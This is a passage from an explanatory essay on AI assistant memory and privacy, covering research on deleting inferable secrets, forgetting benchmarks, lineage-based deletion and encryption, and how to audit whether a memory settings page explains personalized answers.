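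Zhang and colleagues state this as a condition. Let D be the disclosure, X the set of deleted messages, and S any smallest combination of evidence that implies the secret. The deletion succeeds if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S.

Deleting a secret so that it can't be worked out requires removing the whole disclosure and at least one message from every combination that reveals the secret. The average secret in MemCut has about 16 such combinations. Breaking them all takes three well-chosen deletions on average, and no secret needs more than five.

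The researchers also checked that the evidence works as planned. The model Qwen3.8-Flash worked out 96% to 99% of the secrets from their combined evidence, but none from the best single piece of evidence and none after the researchers removed both the evidence and the disclosure.

### What the assistant finds and what its records still reveal

MemCut tests each secret with a multiple-choice question that has four options and lets the model decline to answer. The wrong options differ from the right one in a single detail, and the model has to answer correctly with the options in two different orders. Zhang and colleagues ask the question in two ways:

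- *Native recovery* is the share of secrets the model gets right when the assistant looks up its own memory in the usual way.
- *Residual recovery* is the share the same model gets right when the researchers skip the lookup and hand it every surviving record that comes from the secret's evidence or disclosure.

MemCut tested five memory designs. Two store the messages unchanged and search them individually or by whole session. The other three, MemoryBank, Nemori and LightMem, also write summaries or narratives from the messages. Each design ran with four recent models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiMo-V2.5.

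The table shows the results, in percent, for the design that searches single messages, with the DeepSeek model.

| Stage | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| After deleting the disclosure and everything derived from it | 59.9 | 98.2 |
| After also deleting the ten messages most similar to the request | 22.6 | 60.1 |
| After instead deleting ten messages that the model chose from the twenty most similar | 10.3 | 44.3 |

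After the disclosure was deleted, the assistant's ordinary lookup still led to the right answer three times in five. Residual recovery from the underlying records was 85% to 99% across all designs and models at this stage. It was still 39% to 76% after the model had chosen ten more messages to delete, twice as many as any secret requires.

The gap between the two measures is the *hidden-risk share*, the proportion of recoverable secrets that the assistant's own lookup misses. For the last row of the table it is

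(44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3 = 76.7%.

A user who tested this assistant by asking it questions would miss about three quarters of the secrets that could still be worked out from its records. Before any deletion, the share missed was 5%. It rose after deletion in all 20 combinations of design and model.

The share rises because the cleanup and the later question use the same search. A message that the search ranks low survives the cleanup and is then hard to find when someone asks about the secret. A differently worded question or a better search might still find it.

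Written summaries can make surviving evidence easier to find. After the disclosure was deleted, LightMem's native recovery fell by only 12 to 20 percentage points, compared with 46 to 50 for MemoryBank, whose lookup returns single messages. LightMem merges several messages into one entry, which can match a question that no single message would. This may matter for assistants that keep a background profile, because a model that condenses many chats could reconstruct a deleted fact without being asked. MemCut does not test whether this happens in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

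### Why the cleanup misses

In the Arden case, the only relevant entries among the model's twenty candidates were the contract and the filing. It deleted both, but every step of the chain remained. Many of the other candidates only looked related, including a booking at the Arden Hotel, an address on Arden Street and a message about a different Nina in human resources. With thirty candidates, the list included the note about the hire, but the model kept it, presumably because it looks like routine business. The chain broke only with fifty candidates, when the model deleted both the dinner and the anniversary booking.

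The pattern held on a wider set of 144 secrets, again with DeepSeek and single messages. Deleting all twenty candidates instead of ten lowered residual recovery only from 52.1% to 50.7%, while choosing ten from sixty candidates lowered it to 39.6%. Choosing from sixty also deleted fewer messages unrelated to the secret, 4.5 of the ten compared with 5.5 when the model chose from twenty.

Over 132 such variations, residual recovery in percent followed a simple line,

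residual recovery ≈ 13 × (8.2 − k),

where k is the average number of evidence messages deleted per secret. By this formula, a cleanup has to remove nearly all of the eight pieces of evidence before recovery reaches zero, although three well-chosen ones would do. These methods remove evidence without checking whether they have broken the chain.

Relation chains were the hardest to delete. In the designs that don't search whole sessions, an average of 72% of them remained recoverable after the model's cleanup, compared with 24% of the secrets that depend on adding numbers. Evidence for a chain shares names with the request but few other words, so a search for similar text ranks it low. Every piece of evidence about Arden mentions Ravi, Nina or the firm, and Zhang and colleagues suggest following those names instead, though they haven't tested this. Following names would also find many harmless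 messages, and a user who wants to hide the connection may still want to keep the anniversary booking.

### When silence looks like forgetting

A system can delete a record, stop giving an answer, or remove a fact's influence on what it does. These three outcomes can look the same from the outside, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

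Many research systems still state a fact after being asked to forget it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, plus models that simply reread the whole conversation, on 50 invented conversations containing 135 requests, in everyday language, to forget something. Some requests were to forget a conclusion that the user had never stated. Each system also processed a version with small talk in place of the requests, so that it could not get credit for forgetting something it had never stored.

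To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information even when asked trick questions, keep the user's other facts, and still be able to learn new ones. No system passed on more than 1.5% of requests, and most passed on none. The standard is strict, because one wrong answer fails the whole request, but the errors were basic. Several systems had no way to delete anything, and a simple search system stored the request to forget as another message.

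Other systems failed to answer questions about facts the user wanted to keep. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, LangMem was the best of the six systems at forgetting, but it could answer only 20% of these questions. It had deleted a street address that no deletion request mentioned. DeepSeek's model, which reread the whole conversation, often said it did not have the information when users asked about unrelated facts. Anyone who tested only the deleted fact would have counted the model's refusal to answer as a success.

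Replacing a fact worked better than deleting one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value was still in the store, and no system resisted more than about 30% of the trick questions designed to bring it out. If Ruth changed "is vegetarian" to "eats meat", the assistant might tell her that she eats meat while both facts remained in the store.

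### DellM: keeping track of what each reply was based on

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, September 2026) proposed a way to find derived copies without searching for similar text. Ohrimenko began with commercial assistants. She told Gemini that she lived in Paris and asked about a nearby river, whether she could swim there, and which museums to visit. She then deleted the messages that named the city and asked for help with a job application that required a preferred location. Gemini gave Paris as the location. Its earlier answers about the Seine and the Louvre were still in the chat.

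Microsoft's Copilot also mentioned a fact after she had removed it from the saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it, because the chat remained. ChatGPT brought up a fact again after she had asked it to forget it. These are single examples from August 2026, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. They fit OpenAI's advice that users may have to delete the chats as well.

Ohrimenko's system, DellM, sits between the user and the model. Whenever the model replies, DellM records which earlier messages were in its context. If the user later deletes message m, DellM also deletes every reply that had m in its context, every reply that had one of those replies in its context, and so on:

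Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context,

where Dep(m) is the full set of messages to delete. Ordinary chatbots include the latest messages each time, so every reply depends on all the earlier ones, and deleting an early message would wipe out most of the conversation. DellM avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the question.

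Ohrimenko tested it on 100 invented people who each told the assistant ten facts about themselves and later asked it to remove one. Small OpenAI models that kept the whole conversation and were told to forget the fact still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about it. DellM answered 2.5%, close to the 1% to 2% that models with no memory got by guessing, and still answered every question about the other facts.

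Deleting messages by similarity alone did much worse in a test with 20 of these people. To remove as much as DellM did, the search had to match so loosely that the share of correct answers about the other facts fell to about 26%.

DellM makes a model worse at recalling earlier conversations, because the model sees only a few old messages at a time. Accuracy on questions about those conversations fell from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with the other. On a set of longer texts, a model using DellM was more accurate than one that kept everything, perhaps because it had less irrelevant text to read. Both models are small, and the tests don't show how the method would work with an assistant that also uses e-mail and files.

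DellM does not link the user's own messages to one another. If Ohrimenko had written "I live in Paris" and, on another day, that she usually runs beside the Seine, deleting the first message would have left the second, because no reply connects them. She suggests searching more loosely for related messages, but that brings back the problem of deleting too much. DellM could also show users everything it is about to delete and ask them to confirm.

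### Forget the Lineage: making copies unreadable

Deleted text can also remain in old backups and in parts of a database that the software no longer uses. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, November 2026) deals with these leftover copies by encrypting the memory. In its example, Alice tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. The assistant writes a summary of the day and records the code as a separate fact. A week later, it writes a profile entry based on the summary.

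In their system, LinEra, each stored text has its own key, and the key of a derived text depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that text:

key(summary) = H(key(message 1), key(message 2), …, r).

H is a function that nobody can compute without all its inputs, and r is a secret value unique to the summary. When Alice asks the assistant to forget message 1, LinEra changes its master key so that it can never produce key(message 1) again. The summary and the profile entry then become unreadable too, wherever copies of them may be, so the software does not have to find them.

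The researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write the memory. The model copied 60 of them word for word into its summaries and facts. The researchers then had the system forget the original messages and counted how many secrets someone with every file and the current keys could recover. The count was 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each text had an independent key, and none with LinEra.

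LinEra also makes innocent text unreadable, since it removes everything that a model wrote with the forgotten message in view, whether or not the message mattered. If a user forgets a random share p of messages, a memory that depends on f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f.

If a memory is based on 3.8 messages, forgetting 1% of all messages leaves it intact with probability 0.99^3.8 ≈ 0.96, so about 4% of such memories should disappear. In the experiment, 3.8% did. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, a memory depended on about 180 messages on average, and forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of all derived memories.

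The assistant can rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages. With session summaries, deletion lowered a score for the accuracy of its answers from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the memory of 169 sessions brought the score back to 27.9 and took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. Writing memories from four messages at a time gave a higher score, 31.8, even before any deletion, and forgetting 1% of messages lowered it only to 30.7. Companies could therefore delete memories with much less computation by having models write them from short passages. But such a profile would contain fewer of the connections OpenAI wants Dreaming to make, such as the one between the marathon and the sprained ankle.

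Ameur and colleagues also examined mem0, the open memory library that did well at getting GPT-4o-mini to use what it remembered. They gave version 2.2.1 six messages containing three secrets, searched for memories on those subjects and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files because mem0's delete function copies the text of the deleted memory into a history table. In a run with 60 messages, six secrets survived in the same way.

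A history table that the model never reads can't change Ruth's dinner suggestions, but it matters a great deal for her privacy, because anyone who obtains the files can read what she deleted. Memory pages don't show this difference.

LinEra doesn't cover implied facts either. Ameur and colleagues point out that if Alice repeats her door code in another message, forgetting the first message leaves the second. The Arden evidence raises the same problem, because the contract, the dinner and the staff list were not derived from the message that disclosed the secret. MemCut's first stage of deletion removes everything derived from the disclosure, much as DellM and LinEra do. At least 85% of the secrets were still recoverable afterward.

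### Recoverable facts and everyday answers

All of these measurements come from research systems whose stores the experimenters could open, list and edit. Outsiders can't give a model every record that Google or OpenAI still holds about Ruth, so she could measure something like native recovery on her own account but not residual recovery. The invented conversations may also contain more evidence than most real ones. Zhang and colleagues made sure that every secret could be worked out in several independent ways, and they leave open how often this happens in practice.

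MemCut also makes recovery easier than it would be in ordinary use. Its question names the subject and offers the right answer among four options, and for residual recovery the model receives only the relevant records out of thousands of messages. Outside the test, a model that reads a complaint about a barbecue while looking up something else may never connect it with iron tablets and an airline meal.

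The test could also miss an influence. The assistant can suggest dinners without concluding that Ruth is vegetarian. If its search returns only the barbecue complaint, it may leave out the lamb because she had a bad time at an event full of meat. Residual recovery would be zero, because one message isn't enough to establish her diet, but the old message would still have changed the assistant's suggestions.

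Saleh and colleagues' comparison would detect this if the tester asked both assistants for thirty dinners instead of a code. None of these studies tested everyday requests like this.

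## What a faithful profile would have to do

Ruth's settings page can only be as faithful as the records behind it. If the assistant doesn't keep track of where an entry came from, or which answers used it, no rewording of the page will recover that information. Making a profile complete, effective and editable therefore places requirements on the whole system:

- The page lists every route by which stored information about Ruth reaches the model, including old chats, connected mail and account details, and names any route whose contents it leaves out.
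- It separates what she said from what the assistant concluded.
- It links each conclusion to the messages or files behind it.
- Each answer comes with a list of the stored items that went into it.
- When she edits an entry, the system also corrects every text that a model derived from it.
- Someone checks the result by comparing answers, because a page can meet all the other requirements on paper and still miss an influence.

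### What the user said and what the assistant concluded

Monteiro and colleagues describe two steps from a conversation to a profile. The system first extracts facts the user stated, which they call *memory*. It then draws conclusions that go beyond those facts, which they call *inference*. In one example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note, mentions waking up with a fever again, and says she can send a client handoff that night. "May feel work pressure while sick" is an inference from these facts.

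Most of ChatGPT's saved memories repeat what the user said, but some are guesses, and the two are mixed together. The Reflective Layer, a tool that Monteiro and colleagues built for their study, separates facts from conclusions. It links each fact to the message it came from and each conclusion to the facts behind it. It also gives each conclusion a confidence score and a sensitivity score. One conclusion, about work pressure, scores 78% for confidence and 84% for sensitivity.

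Participants used the links to work out what had gone wrong. One had pasted in a job description, and the tool recorded a detail of the job as a fact about the applicant. Another had brainstormed for a course and found that the tool had listed acting as an interest. A check for matching words could easily have passed both entries, because the words were in the chats and the tool had only misinterpreted why they were there.

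Users also need to be able to do more than delete the system's conclusions about them. They need to correct wrong ones, and even an accurate conclusion may be private or only temporarily true. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but considered 23 of those not worth the system knowing. Some wanted to keep an inference and restrict who could use it, and others wanted it to expire with the task. The Reflective Layer is a good pattern for the layout of a page, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT has inferred. It draws its own conclusions from exported chats, and Monteiro and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT would form the same ones.

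A company can also require a minimum of evidence before it lists a conclusion. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Meta uses to show Instagram and Facebook users the interests it has inferred about them, so that they can add or suppress some. Meta requires at least three supporting events in a user's own history. Compared with no minimum, this raised the share of listed interests that matched a reference profile from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of the reference profile that the list covered fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. A stricter rule therefore makes a page more accurate, but also less complete if the system keeps using conclusions it no longer lists. Evidence also doesn't guarantee that users will agree, since 41% of the interests they rejected were things they had watched but didn't care about.

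### MaRS: a store with types, origins and links

Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, proposes a memory store called MaRS that would keep most of the necessary records. Each entry has six fields:

n = (c, t, τ, s, w, ρ),

where c is the content, t the type, τ the time of creation, s a sensitivity score from 0 to 1, w the amount of text the entry adds to the context, and ρ the origin. There are four types. Episodic entries record events, semantic entries record general facts, social entries record people and preferences, and task entries record goals and deadlines.

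"Asked for a vegetarian Christmas menu" would be an episodic entry, and "is vegetarian" a social one. The distinction would help with entries like the cough that stays on a list for months, because events, unlike traits, have dates. But the type alone doesn't separate statements from conclusions, so the origin field would have to record which is which.

When a model condenses several episodes into a summary, MaRS adds a link labelled "derivesFrom" from the summary to each episode. It also writes an audit record, with a reason, whenever the system adds, reads, summarizes or removes an entry. Under a rule called provenance closure, the store can keep an entry only if it also keeps everything that entry depends on. If Ruth deletes the Christmas menu, the company has to delete or replace any summary that depends on it.

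Another part of the design works against this rule, because MaRS saves space by replacing groups of episodes with a summary. The links survive, but if the episodes are gone, Ruth can see that the summary had sources but can't read them. Alqithami tested six ways of choosing what to forget in 300 simulated runs, and the best scored about 0.91 out of 1 on a combination of coherence, completed goals, social recall, privacy and cost. The simulations did not test whether an agent's answers followed what was in its store. Links of this kind also don't cover facts that other messages only imply, which is why most of MemCut's secrets survived the deletion of everything derived from them.

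### An assistant that uses only the text the user can see

A company could remove the hidden sources instead of documenting them all. The product would put the displayed text into the assistant's context and leave out everything else about the user, including old chats, mail and the background profile, so the assistant could personalize only from that text.

If the page is the only stored information about Ruth that the model receives, it shows everything stored that can affect an answer. Editing is also simpler, because the assistant answers from a single copy. The company only has to make sure that the process that writes the page doesn't reread the old chats and put "is vegetarian" back after Ruth deletes it. Meta's system keeps the user's additions and suppressions separate from the inferred interests and gives them precedence, so later inference can't silently undo a correction.

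The design doesn't guarantee that every line has an effect, so a stored peanut allergy could still go unused. It also makes the assistant depend on the quality of the text. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, measured this drawback with 200 shoppers who had each rated 24 coats from 1 to 5. The memory library Mem0 turned each shopper's ratings into written notes, and two small models predicted the shopper's ratings of other coats.

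With the notes, Qwen3's predictions were off by 1.16 points on average, compared with 1.69 with no history and 1.07 with the original ratings. Phi-4's average error was 1.06 with the notes and 0.91 with the ratings. Using the notes instead of the full record therefore raised the error by 7.8% for Qwen3 and 16.4% for Phi-4. Always predicting the shopper's own median rating gave an average error of 0.92, so a page with only that number would have done better than the notes. Rating coats is a narrow task, but the result suggests that poor notes harm a text-only assistant's answers more than short ones do.

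Other evidence suggests a smaller loss of quality. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies of recommendation systems that work from a readable profile find them about as accurate as conventional ones, and sometimes more accurate. People may even prefer restricted memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators preferred the answer that drew on stored memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without them in 41.9%. Preference for the answer with memories fell to 34.6% when the instructions encouraged personalization and rose to 43.3% when they called for caution.

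Such figures depend on what the judges know about the user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators preferred the answer written without a profile 62.5% of the time when they knew nothing about the user, but preferred the same answers only 54.8% of the time when they were given the user's true profile. A test judged by strangers would therefore make a restricted assistant look better than it would to its users.

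This design doesn't cover Ruth's chickpeas, because the rule governs what the product adds to the context and her own words are already there. *UXBench Pro* also found that a profile and a conversation contain some of the same information about the user, so an assistant that can't see the old entry may still reach the same conclusion from the way she asks.

### A full log of everything retrieved for each answer

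A company that wants to keep using old chats and mail could instead log every item the product retrieved for an answer and let the user open the log. Claude's visible chat search does part of this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the request that triggered the search, the items it returned, their original sources, signs of their relevance and whether they are still valid. The log should also link each item to the claims, actions and later memories it contributed to, so that the company can trace the effects of any item that turns out to be wrong.

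The model stays as useful, because it can draw on as much as before. The drawback is the log's length. If the product adds 20 memories to every request and Ruth asks ten questions a day, her log grows by 200 lines a day. She can always see which stored items could have shaped an answer, as long as every part of the product writes to the log.

The log does not show which of the 20 memories mattered, and a longer log may not help. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves this for systems that retrieve the same number of memories every time. Suppose an assistant has four memories and always retrieves two, and its answers succeed 60% of the time whichever two it retrieves. The table shows three possible explanations, with invented numbers.

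| Explanation | Success with no memories | Effect of each memory | Success with two | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories help a little | 40% | +10 points | 60% | 50% |
| Memories help a lot | 20% | +20 points | 60% | 40% |
| Memories do harm | 80% | −10 points | 60% | 70% |

All three fit the log perfectly. In general, if the system always retrieves k memories, raising each memory's effect by x and lowering the starting level by k · x leaves every prediction unchanged. The explanations' predictions differ only when the system retrieves a different number of memories, as the last column shows. Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that their logs did not determine the value of any single memory.

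The remedy is to vary how many memories the system retrieves and to include some that it rarely picks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, this raised the share of memories with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.7 points on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations. Behnam measures how much a memory contributes to success, but the same calculation applies to anything a tester might count, such as meatless dishes.

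A company can avoid the problem by rerunning the answer without one item. Zhou and colleagues did this with four reruns per question. If the model had followed a suggestion but gave the same answer in exactly two of the reruns without it, they left the case unscored. Removing items one at a time can still miss items that matter. If "likes tofu recipes" and "gets a vegetable box every Thursday" would each be enough to produce the curry, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear to have no effect.

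The log misses inferences the model makes during a conversation, for much the same reason the text-only rule misses them. When the model guessed Ruth's diet from her chickpeas, the product retrieved nothing, so it has nothing to log.

### A readout of the user model

The remaining design reads the guess from the model's activations, as TalkTuner's dashboard does. It is the only one of the three that can show a conclusion drawn from the current conversation, and reading the activations doesn't change the answers. But it doesn't guarantee that the text on the screen drives the answer, and critics dispute how much a probe's accuracy proves.

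Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, uses Mistral-7B, a small open model, to illustrate the gap between what a model represents and what affects its answers. He named 169 groups to the model, such as people of a certain age who support a certain party, and compared the model's internal arrangement of the groups with their answers to Pew Research Center surveys. The two matched fairly well in some parts of the model, with a correlation of up to 0.63. A probe that read one of these parts came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own predictions did. Yet when he replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the predictions moved by less than 2% of their error.

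A dashboard connected to that part of the model would show information that barely affects what the model writes. Robbani asked about groups rather than the person typing, so this is indirect evidence about user models, but there is no obvious reason the same gap couldn't exist there.

Written descriptions of a model's activations can also be accurate without showing what shapes its answers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges these descriptions claim by claim and counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activations. The standard deliberately leaves out how the model then uses them. The claim "probably vegetarian" could therefore count as faithful even if the recipes the model suggests depend on something else.

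The designs take less work in combination. If the assistant may use only the displayed text, a log has to mark only which lines of the page the assistant used for an answer, and a readout has to cover only the current conversation. Someone would still have to compare answers to find out whether the combination works.

### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a tester wants to know how much of Ruth's personalization her memory page explains. The results in this audit are invented. The tester prepares 100 questions, mixing the relevant, irrelevant and risky kinds that Zhang and colleagues use in ConMem. Because the wording of the answers will differ every time, the tester decides in advance what counts as a different answer to each question, such as whether a dinner contains meat.

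Three accounts get the same questions:

- Ruth's live account, with everything the assistant knows about her;
- an unpersonalized account;
- a fresh account that contains only the text copied from her memory page.

In ChatGPT, temporary chats with and without personalization can stand in for the first two, because they create no memories. Ordinary chats would change what the audit measures, since a hundred questions about food and travel would end up in Ruth's history.

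The live account's answers differ from the unpersonalized account's on 40 of the 100 questions. The fresh account reproduces 25 of these 40, so the display accounts for

25 / 40 = 62.5%

of the personalization. Something the page doesn't show must explain the other 15. The tester can turn off one source at a time and see which differences disappear. Perhaps nine go when the assistant can no longer use old chats and four go when it loses access to her mail, which leaves two unexplained. In ChatGPT it is wise to do this last, because turning off the chat history setting also schedules what the assistant learned from it for deletion.

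The fresh account also differs from the unpersonalized one on five of the other 60 questions. The page therefore predicts 30 changes, and 25 of them (83%) occur in Ruth's real account. The other five come from lines that affect answers when they are the only information available, but apparently not when combined with everything else in the real account.

Now Ruth changes "is vegetarian" to "eats meat". To find out what the edit should do, the tester gives one fresh account the old text and another the new text, and their answers differ on 10 questions. In Ruth's live account, the edit changes only six of those answers, so it is 60% effective. The other four probably still depend on old chats or neighbouring entries. The tester should also check the other 90 answers, because the edit shouldn't change answers about tax or travel.

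This comparison favors the company because the fresh accounts contain no old chats. A laboratory could apply the stricter definition of editability by replaying a copy of Ruth's whole history, edited so that she had always eaten meat.

### How many runs it takes

The figure of 40 is too high if the tester asked each question only once. Two unpersonalized accounts will also give different answers to some questions, perhaps 12 in 100. If x is the true share of personalized answers, and the rest differ by chance 12% of the time, then

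x + 0.12 · (1 − x) = 0.40,

which gives x ≈ 0.32. About eight of the 40 differences would be chance. The tester can't simply subtract them, because the 25 matches contain lucky ones too.

Repeating each question shows which differences are real. Suppose the live account suggests a meatless dinner in 18 of 30 runs and the unpersonalized account in 9 of 30. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of

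√(0.6 · 0.4 / 30 + 0.3 · 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.12.

The true difference probably lies between 6 and 54 points, so thirty runs are just enough to establish that there is one, and ten would be too few. To detect a difference of 10 points, from 30% to 40%, the tester would need about 180 runs per account. Even thirty runs of 100 questions in three accounts produce 9,000 answers, which a company could handle but Ruth could not.

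The more questions a tester asks, the more of them will seem personalized by chance. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each question, about five in 100 will seem personalized even if none are. Gupta made ten main comparisons and so divided the 5% by ten. With 100 questions, the same correction would require much stronger evidence for each one.

The totals are also uncertain. Even if the tester gets all 40 questions right, 25 out of 40 is consistent with a true share of about 47% to 76%. Six out of ten is consistent with 31% to 83%, so the audit can show that the edit fell short but can hardly show by how much.

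A company can run such a test on its real users. To measure the effect of adding an interest, Meta switched off parts of its system for randomly chosen groups of users. On average, Instagram users got a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Switching off all the parts that respond to additions lowered a closely related measure by 33.5 points. Nearly half of the new interests would therefore probably have got a matching video anyway, so the 79.6% alone would greatly exaggerate the effect of an edit.

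### Whether the page should cover guesses made in the moment

The audit misses any guess the model makes about the user from the wording of a question. All three accounts get the same words, so such a guess affects all of them and never appears among the 40 differences. To catch it, the tester would have to ask each question again without wording that hints at who is asking. If eight more answers changed, the page would account for 25 of 48 personalized answers, or 52% instead of 62.5%. Which figure is right depends on whether a memory page should cover such guesses.

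People who think it should can point out that Ruth gets the same lentils either way. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 15 of 18 participants were troubled by how the system could have known something as well as by what it knew. Participants' average comfort rating was 3.17 out of 5 for inferences that felt intrusive but unsurprising, and 1.74 for those that felt both intrusive and surprising. The researchers suggest showing users each new inference with the messages it came from, and letting them accept or reject it before the system uses it again.

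On the other side, a memory page describes what the assistant keeps, and it doesn't keep these guesses. Listing them would create the record that users fear. A guess about an illness would otherwise disappear with the conversation, but if it were listed, anyone holding Ruth's phone could read it. One participant wanted the assistant to forget information from a particular task afterwards. Reviewing guesses after every message would also be tiring. Monteiro and colleagues leave open how to balance that effort against the context lost when users set their preferences once.

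The disagreement is over whether "the request" in the definition of completeness means Ruth's exact words or what she wants. The second reading is better for judging a claim that a page shows what shapes the answers, because a user who reads that claim will think of the lentils, not of where the company stored the reason. But the guess itself should appear beside the answer rather than on the settings page, and the product should discard it with the chat. Guesses that decide which safeguards apply are an exception, and OpenAI already shows the result of its age prediction in the account settings.

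### A short summary or a complete record

OpenAI and Google both show a summary, and the best argument for one is that people read it. In Meta's study, 393 users checked 7,261 displayed interests and rated about 88.5% of them accurate, which would be impractical with a full viewing history. A summary can also show patterns that are hard to see in a long record. A participant in the Reflective Layer study had already looked through his own chat logs, and said the tool brought out things he would not have noticed there.

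But whoever writes the summary decides what to leave out, and the user can't check that choice. European law already limits such summaries in a related setting. A man asked the credit agency CRIF for copies of the documents that contained his personal data and, according to Inside Privacy, got a summarized list instead. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-487/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person who asks for a copy must get a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all the data. This can include extracts or whole documents where the person needs them to exercise their rights.

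The ruling applies to copies that people request, not to what a settings page shows by default, so a company might comply by offering a separate download. The ruling also doesn't favour a raw dump of the database, since the copy has to be intelligible as well as faithful.

Someone still has to choose what goes in the summary, though the choice does less damage if the full text and sources are underneath. Meta ranks the interests it infers and shows a subset. The audit offers a better criterion for an assistant because it measures how much of the personalization a text of any length explains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one page reproduces 25 of the 40 personalized answers, five pages reproduce 33 and the full record reproduces 38. Each of the four extra pages explains two more answers on average. The company can use the audit to put the lines with the largest effects first.

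Ruth may never read five pages, let alone the full record, but she can search them. Searching for "vegetarian" would find the Christmas menu and the newsletter from the cooking school. It would not find the complaint about the barbecue or the question about iron tablets, so she would still need links from each conclusion to its sources.
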